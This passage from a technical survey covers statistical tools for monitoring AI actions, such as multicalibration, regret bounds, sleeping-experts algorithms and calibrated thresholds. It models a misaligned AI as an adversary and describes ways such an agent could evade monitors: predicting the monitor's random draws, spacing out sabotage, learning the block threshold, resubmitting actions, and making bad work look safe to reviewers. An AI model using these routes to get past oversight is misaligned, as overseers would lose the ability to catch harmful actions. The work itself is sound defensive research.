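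A second hardness result uses a weaker assumption, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory (BPP ≠ PSPACE). This result is less striking because the outcomes in its artificial world are infeasible to compute and the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get longer.

Both results rely on worlds constructed for the purpose, so they don't show that ordinary monitoring problems are this hard. They do show that oracle access can support much stronger tests than a record of past predictions. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk-scoring programs, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the programs.

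### Outcomes that are not yes-or-no

An overseer may want to predict how severe a failure will be, or which of several kinds it is. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to such outcomes. One number describes the chances of a yes-or-no outcome, but a monitor for severity has to predict a whole distribution, or only summaries such as the mean and variance. If it assumes that the distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve, and the assumption is wrong, some tests may always be able to tell real outcomes from ones drawn from its predictions. If it predicts only summaries, the definition can limit the tests to features that those summaries determine. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient method for outcomes that are categories, numbers or vectors. The method works with certain infinite classes of tests, and its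 average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, even if an adversary chooses the data. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses the idea to test an existing classifier statistically, including one with more than two classes, by training a distinguisher on held-out data.

### A bound on targeted failures

Outcome indistinguishability can limit how many failures occur in a chosen set of cases. Let the outcome be "this action fails", and let the predicted probability be ε for every action, where ε is the system's overall error rate. Let H be a set of actions, such as the high-stakes ones, with mass h. The argument uses only the test A_H, which returns 1 when an action is in H and fails.

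On simulated outcomes, every action in H fails with probability ε, so

Pr[A_H(x, ỹ) = 1] = εh

On real outcomes, the test returns 1 exactly when a failure falls inside H. If no test in C has a gap larger than δ, the two probabilities differ by at most δ. Therefore

Pr[x is in H and fails] ≤ εh + δ

Dividing by h shows that the failure rate within H is at most ε + δ/h. The average error rate alone guarantees only ε/h.

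In the example of 1,000,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and h is 0.0005, so εh allows half a failure per million actions. If δ is 0.0001, it allows another 100, so at most about 100 of the 500 high-stakes actions can fail. The average alone would allow all 500 to fail. The bound also holds simultaneously for every set that C can recognise, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among those sets.

The argument depends on four premises:

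1. The prediction is ε for every action. If predictions vary, the average prediction within H replaces ε in the bound.
2. C contains the test A_H. Some program in the class must be able to tell from the action itself, before the outcome is known, whether it belongs to H.
3. Indistinguishability holds for the actions that the bound is about. Checks on last month's actions cover next month's only if the mix of actions and the system's behaviour stay the same. Even then, the bound limits the expected number of failures, and chance can push the actual number somewhat higher.
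4. The recorded outcomes are correct. If the overseer records a successful act of sabotage as a success, A_H does not count it.

The bound depends mostly on the third premise, because the definition alone doesn't stop a system from failing on all 500 high-stakes actions. If the system failed on all of them, A_H would return 1 on 0.05% of real records but only 0.00005% of simulated ones. That gap is about five times δ, so the prediction of ε would fail the test. The overseer could then correct the monitor until it gave every high-stakes action a 100% risk. The monitor would be indistinguishable again, but its bound for H would be h + δ, which is no limit at all. An overseer therefore has to check the predictions as well as the guarantee, because the bound for H is low only if the average prediction for H is low.

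Almost all of the allowance in the example comes from δ, so a set with a mass of about δ or less gets no useful protection. The 100 failures could be the 100 most dangerous of the 500 high-stakes actions. To allow at most five high-stakes failures, δ would have to be about 4.5 in a million. Ensuring the same limit through the average alone would require an error rate of five in a million, so the required precision is nearly the same. With the smaller δ, however, the system can still make ordinary mistakes at a rate of 0.1%, and the precision has to come from the overseer's tests instead. This is an advantage if ordinary mistakes are hard to eliminate.

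A_H does not use the monitor's predictions, so the bound requires only no-access indistinguishability, or equivalently multiaccuracy. Sample-access indistinguishability, unlike multiaccuracy, extends the bound to sets that depend on the predictions. Suppose an overseer inspects every action with a predicted risk of 1% or more. If the uninspected high-stakes actions are a fraction h′ of all actions, then failures among them are at most 0.01h′ + δ of all actions.

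### The principle of unpredictable errors

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reached a related idea while trying to formalise the educated guesses that mathematicians make without a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π about it, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculation, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, or 90 in total. Once a calculation shows that the first digit is 5, the guess should rise to 90.5.

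Their principle of unpredictable errors holds that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own mistakes. If G could tell that its guess was probably too low, it should already have raised it. In its simplest form, the principle is

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

so G's best guess of its own error is zero. The difficulty is that G is judging itself. As ARC points out, G could satisfy rules like this by recognising questions about its own guesses and treating them as a special case, without being a good estimator of anything else.

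ARC therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over some distribution of expressions:

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0 for every X in a chosen set of predictors

This version is close to outcome indistinguishability. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome and X is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this version is multiaccuracy with zero tolerance, a name ARC took from the fairness literature. Both require an estimate to leave no information in its errors that a limited set of checks could find, and both depend on which checks are in the set. In one of ARC's examples, Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average and its errors are uncorrelated with the estimate, but anyone who can see c₁ can predict the error exactly.

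Outcome indistinguishability is easier to achieve than the estimator ARC wanted, because it allows some tolerance and its algorithm can learn from recorded outcomes. ARC wanted an estimator that could combine arguments efficiently and whose errors were also uncorrelated with its own estimates. In one test problem, estimating the average product of correlated random variables, Christiano and colleagues show that finding an accurate linear combination of simple estimates is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In another, estimating the permanent of a matrix, linear regression gives an accurate estimator, but its estimates can be negative even when every entry in the matrix is positive and the true value must therefore be positive. They conclude that averaging over a distribution is unlikely to be the right way to formalise the principle, and leave open what would be.

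They also rely on different evidence. A test of outcome indistinguishability compares predictions with observed outcomes. If a kind of catastrophe has never happened, a monitor that gives it a near-zero probability will pass, even if the system could cause it. ARC hopes that a heuristic estimator could instead use an explanation of a neural network's internal mechanisms to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in random samples. That would help most with high-stakes failures, but in 2024 the estimator was still hypothetical, and ARC had shifted most of its effort to modelling the statistics of networks' internal activations.

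## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the cases one after another?

The guarantees described so far assume that all cases come from the same distribution, but an attacker or a misaligned model has no reason to stick to one distribution. Online learning theory drops this assumption, and its theorems limit the learner's total error over the rounds played even if an adversary chooses every case and outcome.

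### The sequential game

The learner is any program that predicts or decides over many rounds and adjusts as results come in, such as a monitor. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary picks a case and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner sets a probability for each possible prediction or action, and draws one at random.
3. The adversary fixes the outcome.
4. The learner sees the outcome.

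*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) specifies that at step 3 the adversary may use the whole history, the current case and even the learner's probabilities, but not the random draw. An adversary that knows the algorithm and the history could work out the probabilities anyway.

The learner must hide its random draw from the adversary. Suppose the learner approves or blocks each action, and the adversary can foresee its choice. The adversary can then make the action bad whenever the learner will approve it and harmless whenever the learner will block it. The learner is wrong in every round, even though one of the two fixed policies, "always approve" or "always block", would have been right at least half the time. A learner that secretly flips a fair coin each round is wrong in about half the rounds, whatever the adversary does.

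The theorems still apply when the adversary is an AI that has read the monitor's source code, weights and full logs. Many colluding copies count as a single adversary. But the theorems require that the AI cannot predict the monitor's random numbers, as it might if both ran on the same machine or if the AI had written the code that generates them. The AI must also not learn the draw until the outcome is settled. A program that does harm only after the monitor has passed it breaks this condition, because its outcome depends on the draw.

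### Regret and its gap

Let ℓ_t(a) be the loss from choosing a in round t, between 0 and 1. In the approve-or-block example, a wrong choice has a loss of 1. If the learner chooses a_t in round t and F is a class of fixed rules, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(a_t) − min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ_t(f)

or the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, derive a standard bound of 4√(T ln|F|) on expected regret, where |F| is the number of rules. Apart from the constant, no algorithm can do better in general. As with Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings, the regret per round shrinks as T grows.

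Suppose 100 of 10,000 rounds are high-stakes. Even without the constant and the logarithm, the bound is √10,000 = 100, so the learner could fail on every high-stakes round and still satisfy it.

A tighter bound would not necessarily help. Suppose the 100 high-stakes actions are all bad, the other 9,900 are all harmless, and F contains only "approve everything" and "block everything". The first rule makes 100 errors and the second makes 9,900, so a learner that approves everything has zero regret, yet it lets through every dangerous action. This happens because regret compares the learner with the rule that is best over the whole sequence, and here that rule is wrong on every high-stakes round.

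### Regret on part of the sequence

Hazan and Seshadhri proposed adaptive regret for environments that change. It is the learner's largest regret on any unbroken stretch of rounds, measured against the best rule for that stretch. If the 100 dangerous actions come together, say during an outage, "block everything" makes no mistakes on that stretch, and a learner that keeps approving has an adaptive regret of 100.

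How much this protects a short stretch depends on whether the bound grows with the total number of rounds, T, or with the length of the stretch. The full version of *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* limits expected adaptive regret to 4√(T(ln|F| + 2 ln T)), where |F| is the number of rules. With 10,000 rounds and two rules, the limit is about 1,750 for every stretch, however short, so it implies nothing about a stretch of 100 rounds. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) called an algorithm strongly adaptive if its regret on each stretch grows with the length of that stretch, apart from factors logarithmic in T. For a stretch of 100 rounds, the main term is then √100 = 10 instead of √10,000 = 100.

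An attacker can evade adaptive regret by spreading the dangerous actions out, one in every 100 rounds. Any long stretch is then mostly harmless, and "approve everything" is the best rule on it. Subsequence regret covers this case because the selected rounds need not be adjacent. Let g(t) be 1 if a selection rule g picks round t and 0 otherwise. For each selection rule g and each comparison rule f, the learner's regret is

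Σ_t g(t) · (ℓ_t(a_t) − ℓ_t(f))

and the guarantee limits this sum for every pair at once. A selection rule might be "the action changes access rights". Like the rule that defines a group, it can't depend on the outcome. Adaptive regret is the special case in which each selection rule picks out one stretch.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Lehrer (2003) and credits Blum and Mansour (2007) with algorithms that are efficient when the learner has few possible actions. In Lehrer's version, a selection rule may also depend on the learner's own choice. For example, a rule could select the rounds on which the learner approved a change to access rights, which an overseer would care about a great deal. Rules like this take more computation. The algorithm in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* must solve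 a set of linear inequalities every round to handle them, but a simple weighted average is enough when the rules don't depend on the learner's choice.

### A sleeping-experts algorithm

The usual way to get low subsequence regret is to use sleeping experts, which are sources of advice that are awake, meaning they give advice, only on some rounds. The learner creates one expert for each pair of a selection rule and a comparison rule. For example, the expert "block changes to access rights" is awake only when an action changes access rights. If the learner does nearly as well as every expert on the rounds when that expert is awake, its subsequence regret is low.

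Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, give a version of an algorithm called Adapt-ML-Prod. With K experts, it works as follows:

1. Give each expert a a weight w_a = 1/K and a learning rate η_a of at most 1/2.
2. When a case arrives, ignore the sleeping experts. Follow awake expert a with probability proportional to η_a·w_a.
3. After the outcome, note the loss ℓ_a that each awake expert's advice led to. The learner's expected loss, L, is the average of these under the probabilities from step 2.
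4. Multiply each awake expert's weight by 1 + η_a(L − ℓ_a). Experts that did better than the learner gain weight, and those that did worse lose it. Sleeping experts keep the weight they had.

The full algorithm also lowers an expert's learning rate as the differences between its losses and the learner's accumulate.

In a simple example with two experts, "approve everything" is always awake, and "block changes to access rights" is awake only for access changes. The 100 bad actions are exactly the access changes, and both learning rates stay at 1/2. On ordinary rounds only the first expert is awake, so the learner approves and the weights don't change. At the first access change the experts have equal weight, so the learner approves with probability 50%. The action is bad, so the weights become 0.375 and 0.625. The learner approves the second access change with probability 37.5%, the third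 with 26%, and the ninth with less than 1%. In expectation, it approves about 1.5 of the 100 bad actions.

Spacing out the attacks makes no difference, because the weights don't change during the ordinary rounds between them. The learner adapts more slowly when there are more experts. If 1,000 experts are awake at every access change and 999 of them always wrongly output "approve", the expected number of bad approvals rises to about 17.

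Those are easy cases, since the same expert is always right. The general bound has a short proof. The probabilities in step 2 make the gains and losses in step 4 cancel, so the weights always sum to 1 and no single weight can exceed 1. Consider an expert that is awake on n rounds, and let r_t = L − ℓ_a on each of them. Its final weight is (1/K) · Π(1 + η·r_t), and this is at most 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x is at least −1/2, gives

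η·Σr_t − η²·Σr_t² ≤ ln K

The sum Σr_t is the learner's regret against this expert. Each r_t² is at most 1, so the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηn. With η = √((ln K)/n), this bound equals 2√(n ln K). It depends on n, the number of rounds on which the expert is awake, and not on the total number of rounds.

Suppose there are 1,000 experts, for instance 500 selection rules each paired with "approve" and with "block". On the 100 high-stakes rounds, √(100 · ln 1000) is about 26, and the constant of 2 raises the bound to about 53. This improves on 100, but it assumes that the learner knew in advance how often each expert would be awake. Sun and colleagues prove an explicit bound for a related algorithm that doesn't need this knowledge. With the same numbers, their bound is about 150, which is more than the 100 rounds available and so guarantees nothing. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, it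 becomes informative only for selection rules that pick more than about 220 rounds, so much rarer cases need a different approach.

Two extensions are useful to an overseer. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) describes how to get adaptive regret from the same method by copying every expert for each possible starting round and keeping each copy asleep until its round. It uses AdaNormalHedge, a sleeping-experts algorithm that needs no tuning, from Luo and Schapire's *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015). Blum and Lykouris point out in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) that the learner can also add experts during the run. An overseer who discovers a new kind of dangerous action during deployment can therefore add a selection rule for it, and the guarantee covers that rule from then on.

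All these bounds limit the learner's errors only relative to the experts' errors. If 50 of the 100 high-stakes actions are bad and no expert can tell which, then "approve" and "block" each make 50 errors on them, and a learner with zero regret may also make 50.

### Calibration against an adversary

A monitor outputs probabilities, so its overseer also wants calibration to survive an adversary. Let p_t be the forecast in round t, and let y_t be 1 if the action fails and 0 otherwise. The cumulative calibration error is

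Σ_v |Σ_{t: p_t = v} (y_t − v)|

so errors can cancel only among rounds with the same forecast. A forecaster whose forecasts are predictable can't keep this small. The adversary makes the action fail whenever the forecast is below 50% and succeed whenever it is 50% or more. Every forecast is then off by at least half, always in the same direction for a given value, and the error after 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000.

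Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can avoid this, even without knowing anything about how the adversary picks outcomes. The expected error over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 rounds if the constant factor is 1.

A later proof in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) explains why this is possible by treating forecasting as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if both players can randomise, it doesn't matter who commits to a strategy first. If the adversary had to go first and reveal the true probability of failure each round, the forecaster could repeat that probability. The theorem therefore implies that the forecaster has a strategy that does equally well when going first.

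The exponent 2/3 comes from rounding, as *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains. If the honest forecaster used a different number every round, no errors could cancel. It therefore rounds to one of m evenly spaced values, which adds a total error of up to T/m. If it uses each value about T/m times, the number of failures at that value varies by chance by about √(T/m), which sums to √(mT) over the m values. The two errors are equal, at T^(2/3), when m = T^(1/3). For 10,000 rounds, m is about 22 and each error is about 464. The exponent 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026), Dagan and colleagues recently proved that a slightly smaller one is achievable.

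An overseer who cannot keep the random draws secret might consider smooth calibration, which pools forecasts that are nearly equal. Noarov and colleagues note that deterministic algorithms can achieve it. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the best possible rate is √T, up to a constant. But smooth calibration offers little protection if the overseer acts on a sharp threshold. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% against the adversary above. The actions forecast at 49.9% all fail and those forecast at 50.1% all succeed, so the errors cancel when smooth calibration pools the two values. An overseer who inspects only actions with a forecast of 50% or more would miss every failure.

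In the sequential game, as with a fixed distribution, forecasts can be calibrated overall but wrong on small groups. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) therefore studied an inspector with many checking rules. Each rule selects certain rounds, such as those that follow a failure or those with a forecast below 1%, and the inspector compares forecasts with outcomes on those rounds alone. For any countable collection of rules, even an infinite one, they constructed a randomised forecaster that passes every check in the long run. The result does not limit the error after any particular number of rounds.

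### Online multicalibration

Computer scientists later gave algorithms with bounds for a finite number of rounds. Lee and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal buckets and limit the error in each cell separately. With tolerance α, every group in a collection G and every bucket must satisfy

(1/T) · |Σ (y_t − p_t)| ≤ α

where the sum covers the rounds in which the case is in the group and the forecast is in the bucket.

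Their simplified algorithm never needs to solve an optimisation problem:

1. For each group and bucket, keep a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. A positive total means that forecasts there have been too low.
2. When a case arrives, look only at the groups that contain it. For each bucket i, combine their totals into a single pressure C_i, which is positive if forecasts in that bucket should rise and negative if they should fall. The weight on a total grows exponentially with its size, so the worst errors dominate.
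3. If the pressure in the top bucket is positive, forecast 1. If the pressure in the bottom bucket is negative, forecast 0.
4. Otherwise, the pressure changes from upward to downward somewhere between two neighbouring buckets. Forecast either the boundary between them or a value just below it, at random, with odds that make the two pressures cancel on average.
5. See the outcome and update the totals.

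Suppose the change comes at 10%. The learner then picks at random between forecasting 9.9% and 10%. An overseer would treat the two numbers alike, but they fall in different buckets. If the action fails, the total rises in whichever bucket the learner used. This increases the error in the lower bucket, where forecasts were already too low, and reduces it in the upper one, where they were too high. The learner sets the odds to balance these effects, so the expected change in the weighted error is close to zero whether the action fails or succeeds. The adversary must not see the draw before choosing the outcome, because it could then choose the one that increases the error every time.

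Collina and colleagues explain why holding the weighted error near zero is enough. They imagine a "hater" who bets each round on which test the forecaster will fail. The hater uses a no-regret algorithm, so its average winnings come within about √((ln K)/T) of what it would have won by always betting on the forecaster's worst test, where K is now the number of tests. The forecaster chooses its odds so that the hater's expected winnings are about zero. The forecaster's error on its worst test is therefore at most about √((ln K)/T).

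Lee and colleagues prove an expected tolerance of

α ≤ 1/(rn) + 4√(ln(2|G|n)/T)

where |G| is the number of groups and 1/(rn) is the spacing between possible forecasts, which the learner can make as fine as it likes. The number of groups appears only inside a logarithm, so an overseer can afford to list a great many. The number of rounds is the harder constraint. With 1,000 groups, 10 buckets and 10,000 rounds, α is about 0.13, or about 1,260 rounds. A group of 100 high-stakes rounds gets no protection from that. To bring the error down to ten percentage points on a group that makes up 1% of rounds, α would have to be 0.001, which takes about 158 million rounds.

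Noarov and colleagues bound the average forecast error on each event, with a tighter bound for events that occur more often. An event is any condition on the history, the case and the forecast, such as "the action changes access rights and its forecast is below 1%". The overseer can therefore ask for unbiased forecasts specifically on the high-stakes actions that nobody will inspect. If an event happens on n_E of T rounds, the average error on those rounds is at most a constant times ln(KT)/√n_E, where K is the number of events and each forecast is a single probability. With 158 million rounds, 10,000 events and a constant of 1, the bound is about two percentage points for an event that happens 1% of the time. With the same constant and number of events but only 10,000 rounds, the bound for an event that happens 100 times is above 100%.

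These are worst-case figures, and later lower bounds show that for multicalibration the T^(2/3) rate can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. The error may be smaller on real sequences. Huang and colleagues use AdaNormalHedge to build a forecaster that doesn't need to know in advance whether the sequence will be easy. It starts with one wide bucket and splits a bucket only after using it often. Each of its sleeping experts checks for forecasts that are too high, or too low, in one bucket and one group from a given starting round. Without groups, if the underlying failure rate changes only a few times, dividing the sequence into J steady periods, the calibration error grows roughly as √(JT). With four periods and 10,000 rounds, that is 200 instead of the worst-case 464, ignoring logarithmic factors.

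### Logical induction

The same idea appears in work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices satisfy the paper's criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

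Meeting this criterion is much like passing a set of checking rules. If an efficient program selects infinitely many statements from a sequence, and their prices are too low on average, a trader could keep buying them and make unlimited profits, which the criterion forbids. The average price of the selected statements must therefore approach the fraction that are true. This holds for every efficiently computable selection rule at once, and nobody has to list the groups in advance.

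The result's weakness for an overseer is that it holds only in the limit. It sets no bound on how long the prices may stay wrong on a particular subsequence, and it guarantees nothing for a rule that selects only 100 statements. The average bias converges to zero if the truth of each selected statement becomes computable before the next one comes up. Without that condition, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average bias keeps returning close to zero, and it may drift away in between.

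### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In Roth's textbook version of the game, as in the others, the learner sees the true outcome at the end of every round. Oversight often fails to meet this condition in two ways.

The learner may never observe an action's outcome, because overseers inspect only some actions and nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done. If the overseer inspects a random fraction q of rounds, the learner can weight each inspected outcome by 1/q, which keeps its estimates right on average but makes them noisier. The standard regret bound then grows by a factor of about 1/√q. Inspecting 1% of rounds makes the bound ten times larger, and only about one of the 100 high-stakes rounds gets inspected. If a known rule identifies those 100 rounds, the overseer can inspect them all, which is far better. The overseer must also keep the randomly chosen rounds secret,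 or the adversary will behave well on them. Letting a few blocked actions through at random would reveal what they do, but no overseer should try this with actions that can do unacceptable harm.

The outcome may also come too late. A flaw that an AI system plants in training code might surface only months later. If every outcome arrives d rounds late, the overseer can run d copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy sees its last outcome before its next turn. Over T rounds, each copy has regret of about √(T/d), so the total is about √(dT). With 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, total regret is about 1,000, compared with 100 without the delay. An adversary that can choose when to act might do even more damage by taking all 100 high-stakes actions before the first outcome arrives and the learner can adjust.

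## What can an overseer do with predictions that are right on every group?

A multicalibrated monitor helps prevent failures only if the overseer acts on its predictions, such as by blocking an action, inspecting it or asking a person to decide. If an AI agent sabotages 30% of its changes to access rights, the monitor reports a 30% risk for those changes but does not stop them.

### A threshold rule

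The simplest policy is to let an action pass if its predicted risk is at most some threshold τ and stop the rest. If the monitor is multicalibrated, this policy limits the failure rate among passed actions in every group in the test class.

Let P(S, passed) be the fraction of all actions that belong to group S and pass. The failures among them, as a fraction of all actions, are

Σ_{v ≤ τ} E[ 1[x in S] · 1[p(x) = v] · y ]

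= Σ_{v ≤ τ} v · P(x in S, p(x) = v) + Σ_{v ≤ τ} E[ 1[x in S] · 1[p(x) = v] · (y − v) ]

The first sum in the second line is the failure rate that the monitor predicted. It is at most τ · P(S, passed), because no passed action has a prediction above τ. The second sum is the monitor's error. It is at most α, because weighted multicalibration limits the total size of the errors over all prediction levels. Dividing by P(S, passed) gives

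failure rate among passed actions in S ≤ τ + α / P(S, passed)

With τ = 0.1%, α = 0.0001 and a passed group of mass 2%, the bound is 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%. The 0.5% comes from the tolerance α and would remain even if the threshold τ were zero. This term grows as the group shrinks, so the rule is weak for very rare cases.

The bound requires α to limit the sum over levels, which is also the measure used in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026). If α limited each level separately, ten levels at or below the threshold could each add 0.5%, and the bound would be 5.1%.

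An overseer with one fixed threshold could use a weaker condition than full multicalibration, because the derivation uses only the total error among passed actions. One such condition is decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average over the cases that lead to the same decision. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that under decision calibration, acting as if the forecast were the true probability is the best policy against the worst case. With other kinds of partial calibration, the decision-maker may have to adjust the forecast before acting on it.

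The rule can stop many harmless actions. In the earlier code-change example, the corrected monitor gave each of the 2,000 access changes a 30% chance of being bad and each of the other 98,000 changes a 0.41% chance. A threshold of 1% stops all the access changes, of which 1,400 are harmless, and lets through 400 bad changes among the rest. A threshold of 0.1% stops everything, which satisfies the bound but leaves the agent useless. The overseer needs a monitor that separates good actions from bad ones and also gives the right probabilities.

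The bound also assumes that the agent behaves as it did when the overseer measured α. An agent that learns the threshold might switch to failures that the monitor rates at 0.05%. Online versions of multicalibration allow for such a switch, but the agent can still succeed for a while before the predictions adjust.

### One monitor for many decision-makers

As in the umbrella example, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If stopping a harmless action causes a loss of 1 and letting a failure through causes a loss of c, the threshold is 1/(1 + c). A team working on a test server might set c = 9 and stop actions with a predicted failure probability above 10%, while a team guarding model weights might set c = 999 and stop those above 0.1%.

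Training a separate classifier for each team is wasteful, and one team's classifier may be of little use to another. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, where the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best rule for a 50% threshold is the line x₁ = x₂. For a 10% threshold it is x₁ = x₂/9. This line has a different slope, so shifting the cut-off of one rule cannot produce the other. A predictor that gave the true probability would serve both teams.

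An omnipredictor is a substitute for that ideal predictor. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from decision t when the outcome is y. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class of decision rules if, for every loss in the family, there is a simple function k of the prediction such that

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ min over rules c in the class of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ

Each decision-maker treats the prediction as the true probability and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. Nobody needs to retrain the predictor or look at the data again, even if the loss was unknown during training. In Gopalan and colleagues' medical example, the same estimated probability that a patient is infectious can inform decisions about a walk outside and about a shift in a nursing home.

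They prove that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for every convex loss that changes at a limited rate, with δ = 2αB. Here B is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the decision, and α limits the average covariance between a rule's output and the outcome among cases with the same prediction. The proof compares the predictor with any rule c on the cases that receive one prediction v:

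1. Replace c's decisions by two averages, one over the cases that turn out positive and one over the rest. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss.
2. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, since otherwise c would reveal something about the outcome that v does not. Replacing both with a single average costs at most 2αB over the whole population.
3. The rule now makes one decision for all these cases. The best single decision for an event of probability v is k(v), which is what the omnipredictor already recommends.

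The guarantee is weaker when the stakes are higher. If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, then B = 1,000, and with α = 0.0001 the allowed excess loss is 0.2 per action. Over a million actions, that equals the loss from 200 missed failures. For a group of mass μ, the allowed excess loss is up to 2/μ times as large if the rules' outputs lie between 0 and 1. The group guarantee also requires the test class to contain every comparison rule restricted to that group.

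*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that needs only calibration and multiaccuracy and also covers non-convex losses. But the multiaccuracy must hold for functions built from the losses, so the designer has to know roughly which losses matter. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction. To reach an error of ε, the best methods need on the order of 1/ε³ labelled cases for multicalibration but only 1/ε² for omniprediction. *Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to any loss on any subgroup, which suits overseers who also care about particular groups.

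One predictor cannot serve every possible user. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimises it. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that no online algorithm can drive average regret to zero for all bounded proper losses at once, even when the comparison class has only two linear predictors. An algorithm can do this for the mixable proper losses, a large subfamily that includes the squared and logarithmic losses.

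Until recently, the most data-efficient methods produced randomised predictors, which could give the same case different predictions. An agent could exploit this by resubmitting a blocked action until it got a low prediction. Noarov and Roth removed the randomness while increasing the data needed by at most logarithmic factors. Their result applies when cases come from a fixed distribution. A monitor facing an adversary who adapts to its predictions still needs secret random draws.

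### Combining the monitor with a person's judgement

Often a person makes the final decision, and that person may know things the monitor does not. Ordinary calibration can then be misleading. Suppose a reviewer looks at 800 actions and is either unconcerned or worried about each one before seeing the monitor's estimate:

| | Monitor gives 10% | Monitor gives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer unconcerned | 0 of 300 fail | 60 of 100 fail |
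| Reviewer worried | 40 of 100 fail | 60 of 300 fail |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 400 actions with an estimate of 10% (first column) fail, as do 120 of the 400 with an estimate of 30% (second column). The reviewer's worry is informative too, because 25% of the actions that worry the reviewer fail and only 15% of the others do. But among the actions that worry the reviewer, those with the lower estimate are twice as likely to fail. If inspection is worthwhile at a risk of 30% or more, the best policy for these actions is to inspect the ones with an estimate of 10% and skip the ones with an estimate of 30%.

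In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a policy monotone if higher confidence, from either the person or the model, never makes the person less inclined to act. They prove that, for a broad class of payoffs, there are cases where the model is perfectly calibrated but every monotone policy is worse than the best policy. This can happen even if the model gives the true probability given its inputs, because the person's confidence may depend on information the model doesn't have.

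Their remedy is to multicalibrate the model on groups defined by the person's own confidence. In the example, the two groups are "reviewer unconcerned" and "reviewer worried", and the corrected estimates for the four cells are 0%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The reviewer can now inspect whenever the estimate is at least 30%. In general, if the model is multicalibrated on these groups with tolerance α/2, some monotone policy comes within a constant times α of the best policy, where the constant depends on the payoffs. People tend to express confidence in a few distinct levels, so there are few groups to check. However, the model must receive the person's judgement before it gives its own.

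This could help against an AI that is good at making bad work look safe. The actions that the reviewer is confident about would then fail unusually often, and a monitor multicalibrated on that group would predict the high failure rate. The overseer would need a way to learn the true outcomes without relying on the same reviewer. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's data from four tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the model's confidence was better aligned with theirs. This suggests that alignment helps, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

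Multicalibration can also show where human review is worthwhile. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) divides cases into sets within which no model in a chosen class can predict the outcome much better than a constant. If an expert's judgement still correlates with the outcome inside a set, the expert adds something those models lack. Fitting a line to the expert's predictions within the set then reduces the squared error, relative to any model in the class, by at least 4 times the squared covariance between those predictions and the outcome, minus 2α. In a chest X-ray task, algorithms often beat the doctors on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients. An overseer with limited staff could use the same test to decide which actions people should review.

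### Adjusting caution as failures occur

A different approach, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), does not need accurate probabilities. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) combine the objections of several weaker but trusted models and adjust how much those objections count.

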